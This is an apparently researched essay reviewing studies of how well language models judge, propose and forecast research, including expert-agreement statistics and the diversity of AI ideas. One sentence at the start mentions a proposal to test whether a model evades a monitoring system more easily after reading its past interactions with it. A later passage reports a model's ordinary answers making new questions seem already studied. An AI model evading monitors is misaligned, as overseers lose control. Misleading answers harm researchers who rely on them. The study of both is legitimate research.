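Baig and colleagues started with 93 proposals that researchers had pitched to a four-month fellowship run by Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. Claude Opus 4.6 read these and wrote questions that might have led to them. Baig's team added some questions of their own and kept 45. For each question, Opus 4.6 wrote 80 new proposals, and several rounds of selection, mostly by the model, cut these to three. One of the resulting 135 proposals was to test whether a model can more easily get past a monitoring system after reading records of its earlier interactions with that system.

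Ten safety researchers with between six months and four years of experience judged the proposals, with four assigned to each question. They first scored each proposal alone, from 1 (typical of a language model) to 5 (typical of a full-time safety researcher), and rated their confidence as weak, medium or strong. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues compared each researcher with the two in the other pair, because two people who have just talked tend to agree even if neither has learned anything.

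| Researcher's confidence | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| Any | 53% | 49% |

Before discussion, the researchers agreed 53% of the time, barely more than the 50% expected by chance. Baig and colleagues emphasise the rise to 68% after discussion, but that figure covers only judgements made with strong confidence. Across all judgements, agreement fell slightly after discussion. The 68% comes from just 58 comparisons, so its standard error is about 6 percentage points.

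Kahneman and Klein warned that confidence is a poor guide to skill, and that was true here before the discussions. Confidence may have become more useful afterwards because a colleague had had a chance to point out mistakes. Baig and colleagues had a language model sort 129 disagreements by their main cause. In 17% of them one researcher had misread the proposal, and in 9% one didn't know about earlier work. A short conversation can fix both of these, but it is less likely to settle the 23% that came from different expectations about the facts, such as how well a technique would generalise, or the 21% in which researchers weighed importance, tractability and novelty differently.

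For the final test, Baig and colleagues kept pairs in which one researcher was strongly confident after discussion and scored the two proposals at least two points apart. That left 166 pairs, but one proposal appeared in 40 of them, so they limited each proposal to ten pairs, which left 92. In 74 of these, the two proposals answer different questions.

They estimate that other researchers agree with the preferred answer on 77% of these pairs. This is an estimate because often nobody from the other conversation had scored both proposals, so they compared one researcher's score for the first with another's score for the second. On the 50 pairs where one outside researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%. The 77% estimate also depends on which pairs the ten-appearance limit removes, and ranged from 70% to 82% when they removed pairs at random.

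### How far 60% is from guessing

Baig and colleagues tested 19 models, the newest released in July 2026. They showed each model the proposals in both orders and averaged the results, so guessing scores 50%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 came first with 60%, followed by Kimi K3 with 59% and Grok 4.5 with 58%. Claude Opus 5 scored 51%, GPT-5.6 Sol 48% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 41%.

With 92 pairs, the standard error of a guesser's score is 50/√92, or about 5.2 points. Fable 5's score is therefore 1.9 standard errors above chance, and a single model that guessed would do as well about 4% of the time. But Fable 5 had the best score of 19 models, and if all 19 guessed independently, the best would reach 60% about half the time. Neither calculation is exact, because real models make similar mistakes and the pairs share proposals, but the ranking of the models clearly means little.

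The gap between the models and the researchers is more convincing, although it depends heavily on four proposals that appear ten times each. Without them, 52 pairs remain, the estimate for researchers falls to about 70%, and Fable 5 scores 62%. With so few pairs, an 8-point difference could easily be due to chance.

Fable 5 did better when it reasoned for longer, which is the best evidence that it wasn't guessing. Its score rose from 48% at the lowest effort setting to 60% at the highest, and from 46% to 58% when it had to rate each proposal separately. No other model improved with effort in both formats. However, both results used the same 92 pairs, so they are only partly independent.

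Changing the instructions could affect scores as much as changing the model. The standard instructions asked the model to predict a particular researcher's choice and gave it the scoring guide, but no examples of that person's judgements. When Baig and colleagues asked for the model's own opinion instead, Opus 5 rose from 51% to 62% and Fable 5 stayed at 60%, while Claude Sonnet 5 fell from 52% to 46%. The 51% alone therefore doesn't show that Opus 5 has no judgement in this area.

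Worked examples had mixed effects too. Baig and colleagues gave the models researchers' scores and comments on other proposals, along with the scoring guide. Kimi K3 rose from 59% to 66% and GPT-5.6 Sol from 48% to 54%, but Opus 5 fell from 51% to 41%. The models' explanations suggest that they often used the examples to work out a researcher's habits. One explanation described a researcher as giving mostly 3s and marking down projects that relied on synthetic data. Knowing this might help a model predict the researcher's next score, but it is little help in judging whether the project is worth doing.

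### Why the models chose differently

Some models were inconsistent. When Baig and colleagues swapped the order of two proposals, the probability a model gave to each one changed by an average of up to 25 points, depending on the model. Some of this change would have happened without the swap. Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers moved by 24 points after a swap and by 19 points when it answered the same question again in the same order. Fable 5's moved by only 4 points in either case. Less consistent models tended to score lower, even though averaging over both orders should have removed most of the effect.

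The models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered its question. The scoring guide excluded this criterion because all the proposals answered their questions well enough. The models had the same guide as the researchers, but 42% of their explanations focused mainly on this criterion when both proposals in a pair addressed the same question, compared with 5% when the questions differed. When Fable 5 could see the questions, it chose the researchers' favourite in 69% of pairs with different questions but only 31% of pairs with the same question.

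Hiding the question raised the average score of five leading models by 17 points on the pairs that shared a question. There are only 18 such pairs, so the gain is about three more correct answers per model. Hiding the question wasn't a complete fix, because Fable 5's score on the other pairs fell from 69% to 61%.

A third difference is in what the models valued. Baig and colleagues asked five models, in separate questions, which proposal in each pair was more important, more tractable and more novel. The models' overall preferences closely followed their ratings of importance (correlations of 0.56 to 0.83), but those ratings correlated only weakly with the researchers' preferences (0.07 to 0.23). The models' ratings of novelty predicted the researchers' choices better (0.36 to 0.51). This suggests that the models could often tell which proposal was more novel, yet they gave novelty almost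 no weight when they chose.

Models do much better when one proposal contains a definite mistake. *Tampered ML* (Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues, 2026) pairs experiment plans from published machine learning papers with copies that have a small edit, typically 2% of the text, meant to introduce a flaw in the method. The reference answer is the original plan, so it doesn't depend on anyone's preference. Each pair is shown in both orders, and Fable 5 and Opus 5 chose the original both times for 78% to 79% of the 1,858 pairs, where guessing would score 25%. Human reviewers checked a sample, and Ebadian and colleagues estimate from it that 86% of the planted flaws are real. Two of the researchers who built TASTE also worked on this test.

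These models can evidently read a proposal closely enough to find a fault, so their poor results on TASTE probably stem more from how they weigh its merits. Even in the simpler test, models sometimes noticed the flaw but excused it as standard practice, or took extra detail as a sign of rigour. They also had an unflawed copy for comparison, which a real reviewer wouldn't have. When Opus 5 scored each plan separately, it rated the unflawed original higher only 68.8% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

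### Whether agreement means being right

The filtering made the researchers' answers more reliable but the test less like real problem selection. It kept pairs in which somebody felt sure and saw a large difference, so the experts' 77% applies to pairs chosen for being clear. A student choosing between two decent projects needs help with close cases, and the researchers mostly disagreed on those.

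A simple model shows what it would mean if the experts were usually right. Suppose one proposal in each pair really is better, and that the researcher who set the answer and the outside researcher each identify it with probability *r*, making their mistakes independently. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = *r*² + (1 − *r*)²

An agreement of 77% gives *r* ≈ 0.87, so about 13% of the reference answers would be wrong and a perfect judge would score 87%. A model that scored 60% would pick the better proposal about 64% of the time.

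The assumption that the researchers' mistakes are independent is generous. All ten came from a safety fellowship or a safety research centre, and people in a small field read the same papers and share opinions about which methods are promising. If they all overrate the same method, a model that doesn't will lose points. Carrying out both projects in a pair could reveal the mistake. Two of the ten researchers also set 65 of the 92 reference answers, so the test partly measures whether a model shares their taste.

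Opus 4.6 wrote all the proposals, and the selection favoured those that resembled the human-written ones. The researcher who set the answer gave a 4 or a 5 to only eight of the 50 proposals in the final pairs. A model that ranks these poorly might do better on proposals by people, which could differ more in quality, or worse if their merits are harder to judge.

Readers of *TASTE* on LessWrong objected that the comparison with people was unfair because the researchers had discussed their answers and the models hadn't. They also objected that both had little information to base their answers on, since the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, including the discussion, and the models couldn't search the web. One of the test's creators replied that giving a model more time to reason is a more principled equivalent of discussion, but accepted that it might be fairer to conclude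 that models do worse than pairs of researchers who have discussed their answers.

Before discussion, even researchers who were strongly confident and had a two-point gap between their scores agreed with outsiders on only 59% of the pairs with different questions. A researcher working alone for ten minutes might therefore not have done much better than Fable 5.

Experts' preferences can also reflect things other than the quality of an idea. In *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked scientists with recent preprints to rate hypotheses that language models had generated from the puzzles in the scientists' own papers. They collected 25,139 usable sets of ratings. Highly cited scientists were less willing to pursue the hypotheses, even though they rated them no lower for novelty, feasibility or probability of being true. The raters knew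 that the hypotheses came from AI, so some of this reluctance may have been about the source. A model trained to predict willingness would learn that reluctance as well as the scientists' judgement of the ideas.

### Where model judges and experts part ways

Bao and colleagues used the ratings to check the automated judges that many AI studies use in place of experts. They gave three models (Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek R1 and o4-mini Deep Research) the same instructions as the scientists. No model's scores correlated above 0.35 with the scientists' scores for any quality. The models put nearly everything in the upper middle of the nine-point scale, while the scientists marked weak ideas down severely. Encouraging the models to use extreme scores hardly changed this. These models are old by now, but *Think-Probe-Respond* (2026) reports that six models, including Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.4, also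 tended to avoid very high or very low novelty scores.

Training on the experts' ratings helped. Bao and colleagues trained a fairly small open model on pairs of hypotheses that the same scientist had rated. In biology, the model picked the hypothesis the scientist had rated more novel in 69% of pairs. They note that this is higher than the 61% agreement between pairs of reviewers at 46 conferences. But the model hasn't beaten people at the same task, because the reviewers were different people judging whole papers, while the model was predicting one person's ratings of short hypotheses.

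Models and experts can even have opposite preferences when judging research questions. Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria (2026), in *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment*, used language models to reconstruct the research questions behind recent computer science papers. They then gave GPT-5.5 the earlier work each paper had built on and had it write five questions. In 50 cases, two experts and two model judges decided whether GPT-5.5's best question or the paper's question was less obvious.

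| Judge | Preferred GPT-5.5's question | Preferred the authors' question | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 14% | 78% | 8% |
| Expert 2 | 38% | 56% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82% | 8% | 10% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 52% | 18% | 30% |

The model judges may have favoured GPT-5.5 partly because of the scoring rule, which counts a win for GPT-5.5 if any of its five questions outscores the authors' question. If all six questions were equally good and no scores tied, GPT-5.5 would win 5/6 of the time, or 83%. The rule doesn't explain why both experts leaned towards the authors' questions. They complained that many of GPT-5.5's questions were narrow and stayed too close to the earlier papers. Gemini also rated GPT-5.5's questions as more tied to a single source when Sinhahajari and colleagues asked about this directly. As with novelty in TASTE, the model could detect what the experts cared about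 but didn't use it in its overall verdict.

*SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether AI models can judge a proposal's soundness, meaning whether the planned experiments could test the hypothesis. It uses 1,099 proposals reconstructed from papers submitted to a machine learning conference, with the results left out. The reference answers came from the conference reviewers' soundness scores. On average, 12 models approved 91.8% of the sound proposals but also 74.0% of the unsound ones.

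The reviewers had read complete papers, so they may have based some scores on results that the models didn't have. To check, Ho and colleagues had 12 machine learning researchers judge 327 of the proposals without seeing the results. The models still approved 64.8% of the proposals that these researchers judged unsound.

Telling the models to reject a proposal unless it was clearly strong cut the approval of unsound proposals from 74.0% to 19.9%, but approval of sound ones fell to 36.2%, and GPT-5.4 rejected every sound proposal. The strict instructions didn't make the models better at telling the two groups apart. Their average accuracy across sound and unsound proposals was about 59% with the ordinary instructions and 58% with the strict ones, where guessing scores 50%. The models could detect serious faults, though. When Ho and colleagues gave 100 sound proposals experiments that plainly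 didn't fit the hypothesis, GPT-5.4's approval rate under the ordinary instructions fell from 77% to 1%.

Some later results are more favourable to model judges. For *InsightPro* (2026), three experts scored 72 ideas from six systems that all ran on GPT-6 Astra, a newer model than any in the studies above. The experts' scores correlated with one another at 0.57 on average, and Astra's correlated with theirs at 0.59. Soundness was the only quality on which Astra agreed with the experts less than they agreed with one another. Astra generated all the ideas, so the comparison can't show whether it favours its own work over people's.

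In *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), a model judge compared finished reports by AI agents and agreed with individual experts 68% of the time, more often than two experts agreed with each other. The comparison used only ten pairs of reports, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 54% to 80%. A judge can also agree with experts more often than they agree with each other just by being more consistent than a typical expert. If each expert independently picks the better report 70% of the time, two experts agree 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²), while a judge that is always right agrees with each of them 70% of the time.

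A model's ordinary answers can also be less accurate than its judgement when asked directly. In *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old*, Zyskind (2026) tested GPT-6 Astra on 40 open questions from newly accepted papers. When asked directly, Astra correctly judged 98% of them to be unstudied, but only 8% of its ordinary answers made this plain. The ordinary answers tended to make the questions sound partly answered. When Zyskind instead built each answer from the model's direct judgement and separate checks of the papers it cited, the share rose to 95%. A researcher who had read only the ordinary answers might have dropped a good question because it seemed to have been studied already.

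## Proposing new problems, and how AI proposals differ from human ones

Language models can propose research problems quickly and cheaply, and in 2024 experts judged some AI ideas more novel than ideas from working researchers. Researchers have since carried out some of those ideas and compared large batches of AI proposals with work that scientists later published.

### The same ideas before and after the work

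For *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) recruited 49 researchers in natural language processing and gave each ten days to write up one idea. All the ideas proposed new ways to prompt a language model, so that other researchers could later test them without expensive computers. An agent running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet worked on the same topics. It retrieved related papers, wrote 4,000 rough ideas for each topic, discarded near-duplicates and ranked the rest by comparing them in pairs. A language model then put every idea into the same writing style, and 79 researchers scored them without knowing where they came from.

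The AI ideas averaged 5.64 out of 10 for novelty and the human ideas 4.84, a difference that was statistically significant in three tests. The AI ideas scored slightly lower for feasibility (6.34 against 6.61) and slightly higher overall (4.85 against 4.68), but chance could explain both differences.

The writers' ideas were not their best work. Of the 49, 37 thought of an idea on the spot, and on average they placed it in the top 43% of their own past ideas, only a little above the middle. The reviewers also disagreed a great deal. Si and colleagues split each idea's reviewers into two groups and checked whether the groups agreed about the best and worst ideas. They agreed 56.1% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance and 66% for reviewers of finished papers at NeurIPS in 2021. Overall scores correlated strongly with excitement (0.85) and novelty (0.73) but barely with feasibility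 (0.10), so an idea could score well by sounding new, whether or not it would work.

To see which ideas worked, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, had 43 researchers each carry one out. The researchers chose their topics and were then randomly assigned ideas, 19 from people and 24 from the AI agent. Each spent about 100 hours running experiments and writing a short paper, and could change details such as the dataset but not the central method. Another 58 researchers reviewed the results without knowing whose ideas they were.

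| Score out of 10 | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The AI ideas initially scored higher than the human ideas on all four measures, but ended up lower on all of them. Their scores fell much more than those of the human ideas, and the difference between the two drops is too large to be due to chance. The small human lead at the end could easily be due to chance, because there were only 43 projects.

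Luck may explain part of the fall. The 24 AI ideas averaged 5.65 for excitement before anyone tried them. In the earlier study, the agent's top-ranked ideas averaged only 5.18, and a set that one of the researchers picked from its output averaged 5.45. If the 24 had drawn generous reviewers, a second set of reviewers would have scored them 0.2 to 0.5 points lower even if nobody had tried the ideas, but that would still leave most of the 1.76-point fall unexplained.

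The rest seems to come from what the reviewers could see. When they read a proposal, they often assumed the method would work, and one wrote that it would make a solid paper if the experiments succeeded. When they read the finished paper, they could see that a method barely beat a simpler one, or that nobody had compared it with a strong alternative. Some AI ideas were also too ambitious. Six called for people to evaluate the results, such as native speakers of several languages, and the researchers switched to automatic scoring to save time and money. But leaving those six out didn't change the conclusions.

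These results show that experts can overrate untried AI ideas much more than untried human ones. They come from a 2024 model and one narrow kind of research, so we can't use them to judge how good AI ideas are now.

### Comparing proposals with the next year's papers

Carrying out 43 ideas took more than 4,000 hours, so few teams will repeat this. For their benchmark, IdeaTaste, Zhong and colleagues used a reference answer that takes less work to obtain: the papers a field goes on to publish. They covered four areas of computer science: machine learning systems, code generation, automated research and world models (AI systems that predict how an environment will change). For each area, they collected tens of thousands of papers from 2025 and earlier for the agents to search, and set aside between 1,136 and 5,188 papers from January to August 2026. Each agent had at most 20 steps to search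 the older papers, take notes and write one proposal. Zhong and colleagues then grouped the proposals into populations of 300 and compared each with the 2026 papers in two ways.

The first score, citation matching, measures whether the agents build on the same literature as the human authors. The overlap between a proposal and a paper is the number of sources that both cite, divided by the number that at least one of them cites. If each cites 20 older papers and they have 5 in common, the overlap is 5/35, or 14%. Let *a* be the average overlap between each proposal and its closest 2026 paper, and *b* the average overlap between each 2026 paper and its closest proposal. The score is

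2*ab* / (*a* + *b*)

which is high only if both averages are high. Three hundred versions of one popular paper would give a high *a* but a low *b*, because most of the 2026 papers would have no proposal close to them. If *a* were 8% and *b* were 4%, the score would be 5.3%.

For the other score, idea matching, a language model summarises each abstract under five headings: type of contribution, problem, motivation, approach and research plan. Software finds the five proposals most similar to each 2026 paper, and another model checks whether any of them matches the paper under each heading. Rare matches count for more. If a fraction *p* of the 2026 papers match another 2026 paper under a heading, that heading's weight is −log₂ *p*. Among the 2026 papers on world models, 29% shared a motivation with another paper and 7% shared an approach, so those headings have weights of about 1.8 and 3.8.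 The score is the weighted share of headings that the proposals match, averaged over the 2026 papers.

Human researchers wouldn't score anywhere near 100%, because papers from the same year mostly differ. Zhong and colleagues therefore score the 2026 papers against one another and call the result the human level. In world models, it is 16.38% for citations and 13.87% for ideas. When they gave agents running on Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite a topic each, those agents scored 5.33% and 3.86%. As shares of the human level, that is

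5.33 / 16.38 ≈ 33% for citations, and 3.86 / 13.87 ≈ 28% for ideas.

The experiments produced more than 90,000 proposals. On average, the agents reached about 26% of the human level on citations and 18% on ideas, and no population of agents reached half the human level on either score.

Telling the agents more about their field did little to help. Some received a list of the most common tasks and methods in 2025, with the share of papers devoted to each. In 19 of 24 comparisons, these agents had the lowest citation matching of the four set-ups. For two of the models, Zhong and colleagues also increased the number of proposals to match the number of 2026 papers, a 17-fold increase in the largest area. The scores rose slowly and then levelled off well below the human level.

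Zhong and colleagues conclude that the agents are weakest at turning a problem into an approach. One of their examples concerns language models that contain many parts called experts and use only a few of them for each piece of text. Fetching an expert from slow memory takes time. In a 2026 paper, researchers retrained the component that selects experts to favour recently used ones. One AI proposal contained the same idea, while another would have left the model unchanged and tried to predict which experts it would need next.

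The agents also rarely found the same problems as human authors. In world models, 25.1% of the 2026 papers shared a problem with another 2026 paper, but only 2.7% shared one with a proposal from DeepSeek-V4-Flash, even when its agents had assigned topics. That is 11% of the human level, only slightly above the 9% for approaches. In automated research, however, agents that could read one another's proposals took up nearly all the broad tasks that human authors worked on, so they seem to have asked different questions about the same subjects.

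### Whether a low score means poor taste

None of the six models Zhong and colleagues tested was a leading one in late 2026. They included Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, from Anthropic's and Google's smaller and cheaper lines, and Llama 4 Scout, which dates from April 2025. A stronger model might do better, but these results give little reason to expect it. The two models trained before 2026 reached 26% of the human level on ideas, and the four newer ones reached only 14%, even though some of those might have seen 2026 papers in training.

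The human authors also had information the agents lacked. Someone who published in August 2026 could have read seven months of new papers, heard about unpublished work and changed plans after a failed experiment. Some research groups probably published two related papers in the same year, which would match each other. All of this raises the human level, even if the humans' taste is no better than the agents'. It would have been fairer to ask researchers to write proposals in December 2025 from the same papers, but nobody did that.

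The most serious objection is that matching rewards conformity. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that the scores measure agreement with a community's choices, not the merit of those choices, and matching a weak 2026 paper counts as much as matching a strong one. In a separate review, experts gave Llama 4 Scout's proposals the lowest overall rating, 22.5 out of 100, although those proposals had matched the most human ideas. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's proposals matched very few but were rated 46.9, close to the 49.5 for the 2026 papers. The experts saw only 16 proposals from each model, but the gap is large enough to take seriously.

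An AI proposal that matches nothing could be an opportunity that the whole field missed, or a bad idea. To find out which is more common, eleven expert reviewers scored 96 AI proposals and 96 papers from 2026. They judged each from its title, abstract and summary, without being told its source. Half the documents in each group had a match in the other group.

| Score out of 100 | Matched proposals | Matched papers | Unmatched proposals | Unmatched papers |
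|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected success | 54.2 | 69.0 | 46.6 | 72.4 |
| Feasibility | 66.2 | 74.5 | 61.5 | 76.3 |
| Overall rating | 39.2 | 50.0 | 37.9 | 49.0 |

The proposals scored about 11 points below the papers overall, whether or not they had a match. But the gap in expected success was 15 points for matched documents and 26 for unmatched ones. Zhong and colleagues take this as a sign that the unmatched proposals were mostly weaker directions, not overlooked opportunities. If so, the low matching scores reflect more than a tendency to propose unconventional directions.

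The comparison with papers probably exaggerates this, because reviewers could often see from a paper's abstract that the work had succeeded. Comparing the two groups of proposals is fairer, since nobody had carried out any of them. The unmatched proposals scored 7.6 points lower for expected success but only 1.3 points lower overall. With 48 proposals in each group, even the larger difference could be partly due to chance.

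Reviewers could also often guess the source. They labelled the AI proposals as AI-generated in 86% of their reviews, and the human papers as AI-generated in 39%, so a low opinion of AI could have affected the scores. They were also predicting the success of untried ideas, which reviewers in the earlier studies did badly, although those reviewers' mistakes favoured AI. The review makes it unlikely that most unmatched proposals are excellent, but a few might be, and the only way to find out is to try them.

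### A habit of combining things

AI ideas also differ from human ones in kind. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (Chen, Zhao and Cohan, 2026) started with 11,683 papers from leading machine learning conferences and the journal *Nature Communications*. For each paper, a language model identified four to eight earlier studies that had probably inspired it. Nine models then read the titles and abstracts of those studies, and each proposed a new idea.

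Another model gave every idea two labels, one for why the work was needed and one for how it would contribute, each chosen from seven options. Two of the researchers checked the labels on 150 papers and mostly agreed with them (average kappa above 0.8 for both kinds).

One of the reasons for doing the work was "bridging", the need to join two disconnected lines of research. For example, if some papers study how bacteria survive antibiotics and others study how they survive heat, the reason would be that nobody has connected the two. Bridging motivated 12.1% of the human ideas and 47.1% to 64.2% of the AI ideas, depending on the model. The corresponding way of contributing is synthesis, or combining existing methods into one. It was the main method in 5.1% of human ideas and 22.5% to 38.7% of AI ideas.

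Chen and colleagues then reduced each idea to one sentence and identified its main verb. The two models they examined used "integrate" in 34.2% of their ideas, compared with 2.35% for people. People used "replace" in 9.1% of their ideas, compared with 0.9% for the models. People more often changed one part of an existing method.

Letting the models reason for longer raised the share of bridging ideas from 49.7% to 71.1% for Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and from 52.2% to 59.1% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Giving them summaries of the full papers didn't bring either model closer to the human pattern. Vague writing doesn't fully explain the difference, because Claude Sonnet 4.6 was about as precise as the human authors in identifying what limited existing work and still proposed far more bridging ideas.

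The task may have encouraged bridging, because the models received several papers at once and were told to look for gaps across them. The human authors did not start from such a list, which Chen and colleagues inferred afterwards from each finished paper. The preference remained when they reworded the instructions, but every version still gave the models a handful of papers to start from. The human ideas had also passed review by a conference or journal. If reviewers tend to reject papers that merely combine existing methods, the ideas that people have but never publish may look more like the models' ideas.

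### Thousands of ideas, but few different ones

A single idea that joins two lines of research is fine, but it is a problem if a model proposes the same kind of idea every time. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) points out that a thousand ideas could each count as novel compared with the literature and still follow a handful of templates. Nobody would notice this repetition from scores for individual ideas.

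The agent that Si and colleagues built in 2024 often repeated its ideas. Although it was given the titles of its earlier ideas and told not to repeat them, only about 200 of its 4,000 ideas on each topic were not near-duplicates. *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar pattern outside research, where separate sessions with a language model tend to produce less varied ideas than separate people do.

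Switching between models doesn't necessarily produce very different ideas. When Chen and colleagues gave Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash the same earlier papers, the two models' ideas were closer to each other than to the human idea. The models' ideas scored 0.83 against each other, and 0.72 and 0.78 against the human idea, on a measure of similarity in meaning where identical texts score 1. *IDEAFix* (2026) also found that models from different companies gave similar answers to general creative tasks, and that these answers leaned strongly towards digital technology.

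Agents make more varied proposals if they have different starting points. Zhong and colleagues measured variety by how little a population's proposals have in common, using the same five headings and weights as before. In world-model research, the human papers scored 84% for variety. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite scored 19% when its agents could choose any topic in the area and 53% when each had an assigned topic. K2 Horizon, a larger open model, reached 83% when its agents had assigned topics and half of them could also read the other half's proposals. Its idea matching was still only 11% of the human level, so a population of agents can be almost as varied as a human community without having the same ideas.

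Access to other agents' work could also reduce variety. *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) notes that proposals from a group of collaborating agents aren't independent samples, because they come from a shared discussion. Ten agents that have talked to one another may therefore produce much less than ten times the variety of one agent.

### Why a field needs different ideas

A narrow range of ideas is a problem because a field often does better when its members try different approaches. Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, argues this for both rival theories and rival methods. In his example of rival methods, chemists can look for a molecule's structure by taking X-ray photographs or by building models.

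Suppose method A works with probability 0.5 and method B with probability 0.3, independently of each other, and that extra people add nothing once somebody is using a method. If everyone uses A, the field's chance of success is 0.5. If some people switch to B, the field fails only when both methods fail, so its chance is

1 − (1 − 0.5) × (1 − 0.3) = 0.65

The gain depends on how the two methods are related. If they can never both work, which Kitcher assumes to keep the algebra simple, the chances add up to 0.8. If B works only when A does too, splitting the field gains nothing. Two ideas that rely on the same assumption are close to this case, even if they look different.

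In practice, extra people usually help, though less and less as a method becomes crowded. In one version of his model, Kitcher gives a method with *n* people a chance of *p*(1 − e^(−*kn*)), where *p* is its chance with unlimited people and *k* is how quickly their effort pays off. With *N* people in the field, the best number to put on A is

*n* = (*kN* + ln *p*_A − ln *p*_B) / 2*k*

With *k* = 0.05 and 100 people, about 55 should use A and 45 should use B, which raises the chance of success from 0.50 to 0.74. With only 10 people, all of them should use A.

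Kitcher also showed that selfish scientists can arrive at a good split without anyone planning it. Suppose eight chemists all want a prize, and everyone using the successful method has an equal chance of winning it. As in the earlier case, extra people don't improve a method's chances, and the two methods can't both work. If all eight use A, each has about a 6% chance of the prize (0.5/8), while one who moves to B alone has a 30% chance. People will keep moving until five use A and three use B, when everyone has a 10% chance and nobody gains by switching.

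This works because people notice that a method is crowded and see an advantage in trying another. If eight laboratories ask the same language model for its best idea, they might all receive versions of A, and none would know about the others. *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* cites Hao and colleagues' analysis of more than 41 million papers, which found that AI tools made individual scientists more productive but narrowed the range of topics that scientists studied collectively. A funder or a company running many agents could counteract this by giving them different topics.

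In *Epistemic landscapes, optimal search and the division of cognitive labor*, Alexander, Himmelreich and Thompson (2015) examined a later model, by Weisberg and Muldoon, of how scientists search for discoveries. They argue that deliberately looking for new approaches need not be the best strategy, and that errors in the model undermine its case for dividing the work among scientists.

### How scientists balance safe and risky topics

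Human scientists don't spread out evenly across possible problems either. *Tradition and Innovation in Scientists' Research Strategies* (Foster, Rzhetsky and Evans, 2013) studied about 6.5 million biomedical abstracts and treated two chemicals as linked if they appeared in the same article. Between 1983 and 2008, 85.8% of the links in new articles repeated known ones. Another 12.4% were new links between known chemicals, and only 1.8% involved a chemical new to the literature. These shares hardly changed over the period, although the number of untried links grew from 22 to 188 times the number of known ones.

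Safe topics may well be the better choice for a scientist's career, because risky projects are more likely to end without any publication. Articles that only repeated known links received 8.38 citations on average, compared with 11.00 for those with a new link and 12.90 for those with a new chemical. To match a safe project's expected citations, a project on a new link needs 76% (8.38/11.00) of the safe project's chance of success, and a project on a new chemical needs 65%. If 80% of safe projects succeed, the required success rates are 61% for new links and 52% for new chemicals.

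Foster and colleagues think the real chances are lower than this, which would make the safe project the better bet. They couldn't check this, because failed projects don't produce articles to count.

Some scientists take more risks than citations alone would justify, and Foster and colleagues think they hope for exceptional recognition. Winners of 137 prizes in biomedicine and chemistry introduced new chemicals and new links between chemicals more often than other scientists did. Foster and colleagues also distinguished links within a cluster of related chemicals from links between clusters. The winners of the most prestigious prizes stood out for new links within a cluster. This gives some reason to doubt that connecting distant subjects is always the bolder choice. The comparison with the study of AI ideas is loose, though, because the connections in that study are between whole lines of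 research, not between chemicals.

If researchers in other fields are as cautious as those in biomedicine, an agent that matched the 2026 papers perfectly would mostly propose safe work. Such proposals might suit a student who needs a thesis, but they would be less useful to a field with thousands of agents, because its scientists already have good career reasons to do safe projects.

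## Choosing the next step and predicting what will work

After settling on a problem, a researcher still has to decide what to do next, often several times a day. Each decision involves predicting what an experiment would show. Language models have become fairly good at some of these predictions, but predicting a result is different from judging whether it is worth having. The microbiology student can be almost certain that the growth measurements will work and still learn little from them.

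A confident forecast can even be a reason not to run an experiment. If an experiment has two possible outcomes and one has probability *p*, the result provides on average

−*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

bits of information. That is 1 bit when both outcomes are equally likely, but only 0.29 bits when one is 95% likely. A good forecaster can therefore save money by skipping experiments with nearly certain results. The formula leaves out importance, though. Tossing a coin also provides 1 bit, and nobody needs to know how it landed.

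### Predicting published results

An early test of this kind, *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (Luo, Rechardt and colleagues, 2024), used 200 recent journal abstracts. Neuroscientists wrote a second version of each, keeping the background and methods but changing the main result, for example from an increase to a decrease. Another 171 neuroscientists picked the real version 63.4% of the time, while the language models averaged 81.4%. The human score rose only to 66.2% when limited to answers from people who rated themselves most expert on the topic.

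Luo and colleagues took the version with the lower perplexity as the model's choice, rather than asking the model a question. Perplexity is higher when a model assigns lower probabilities to the words in a text. If it gives every word a probability of one in ten, based on the words before it, the perplexity is 10. The larger the difference in perplexity between the two versions, the more often the model's choice was right.

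The models did much worse when they saw only the altered sentences, so they were using the rest of the abstract. Their predictions may not be pure foresight, because scientists write the background after they know the results. An abstract that opens by describing how a brain region supports memory will probably report that damaging the region harms memory. *Beyond Human-Like Processing* (2024) reports that models trained on text written backwards also did very well on this test, and concludes that language models are general pattern learners. Models can apparently learn the patterns in neuroscience abstracts without reading as people do.

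Luo and colleagues also point out that a result a model predicts with confidence might be only an incremental advance, while a study that contradicts the model could be a breakthrough. If a laboratory ran only the experiments its model predicted would succeed, it would miss those breakthroughs.

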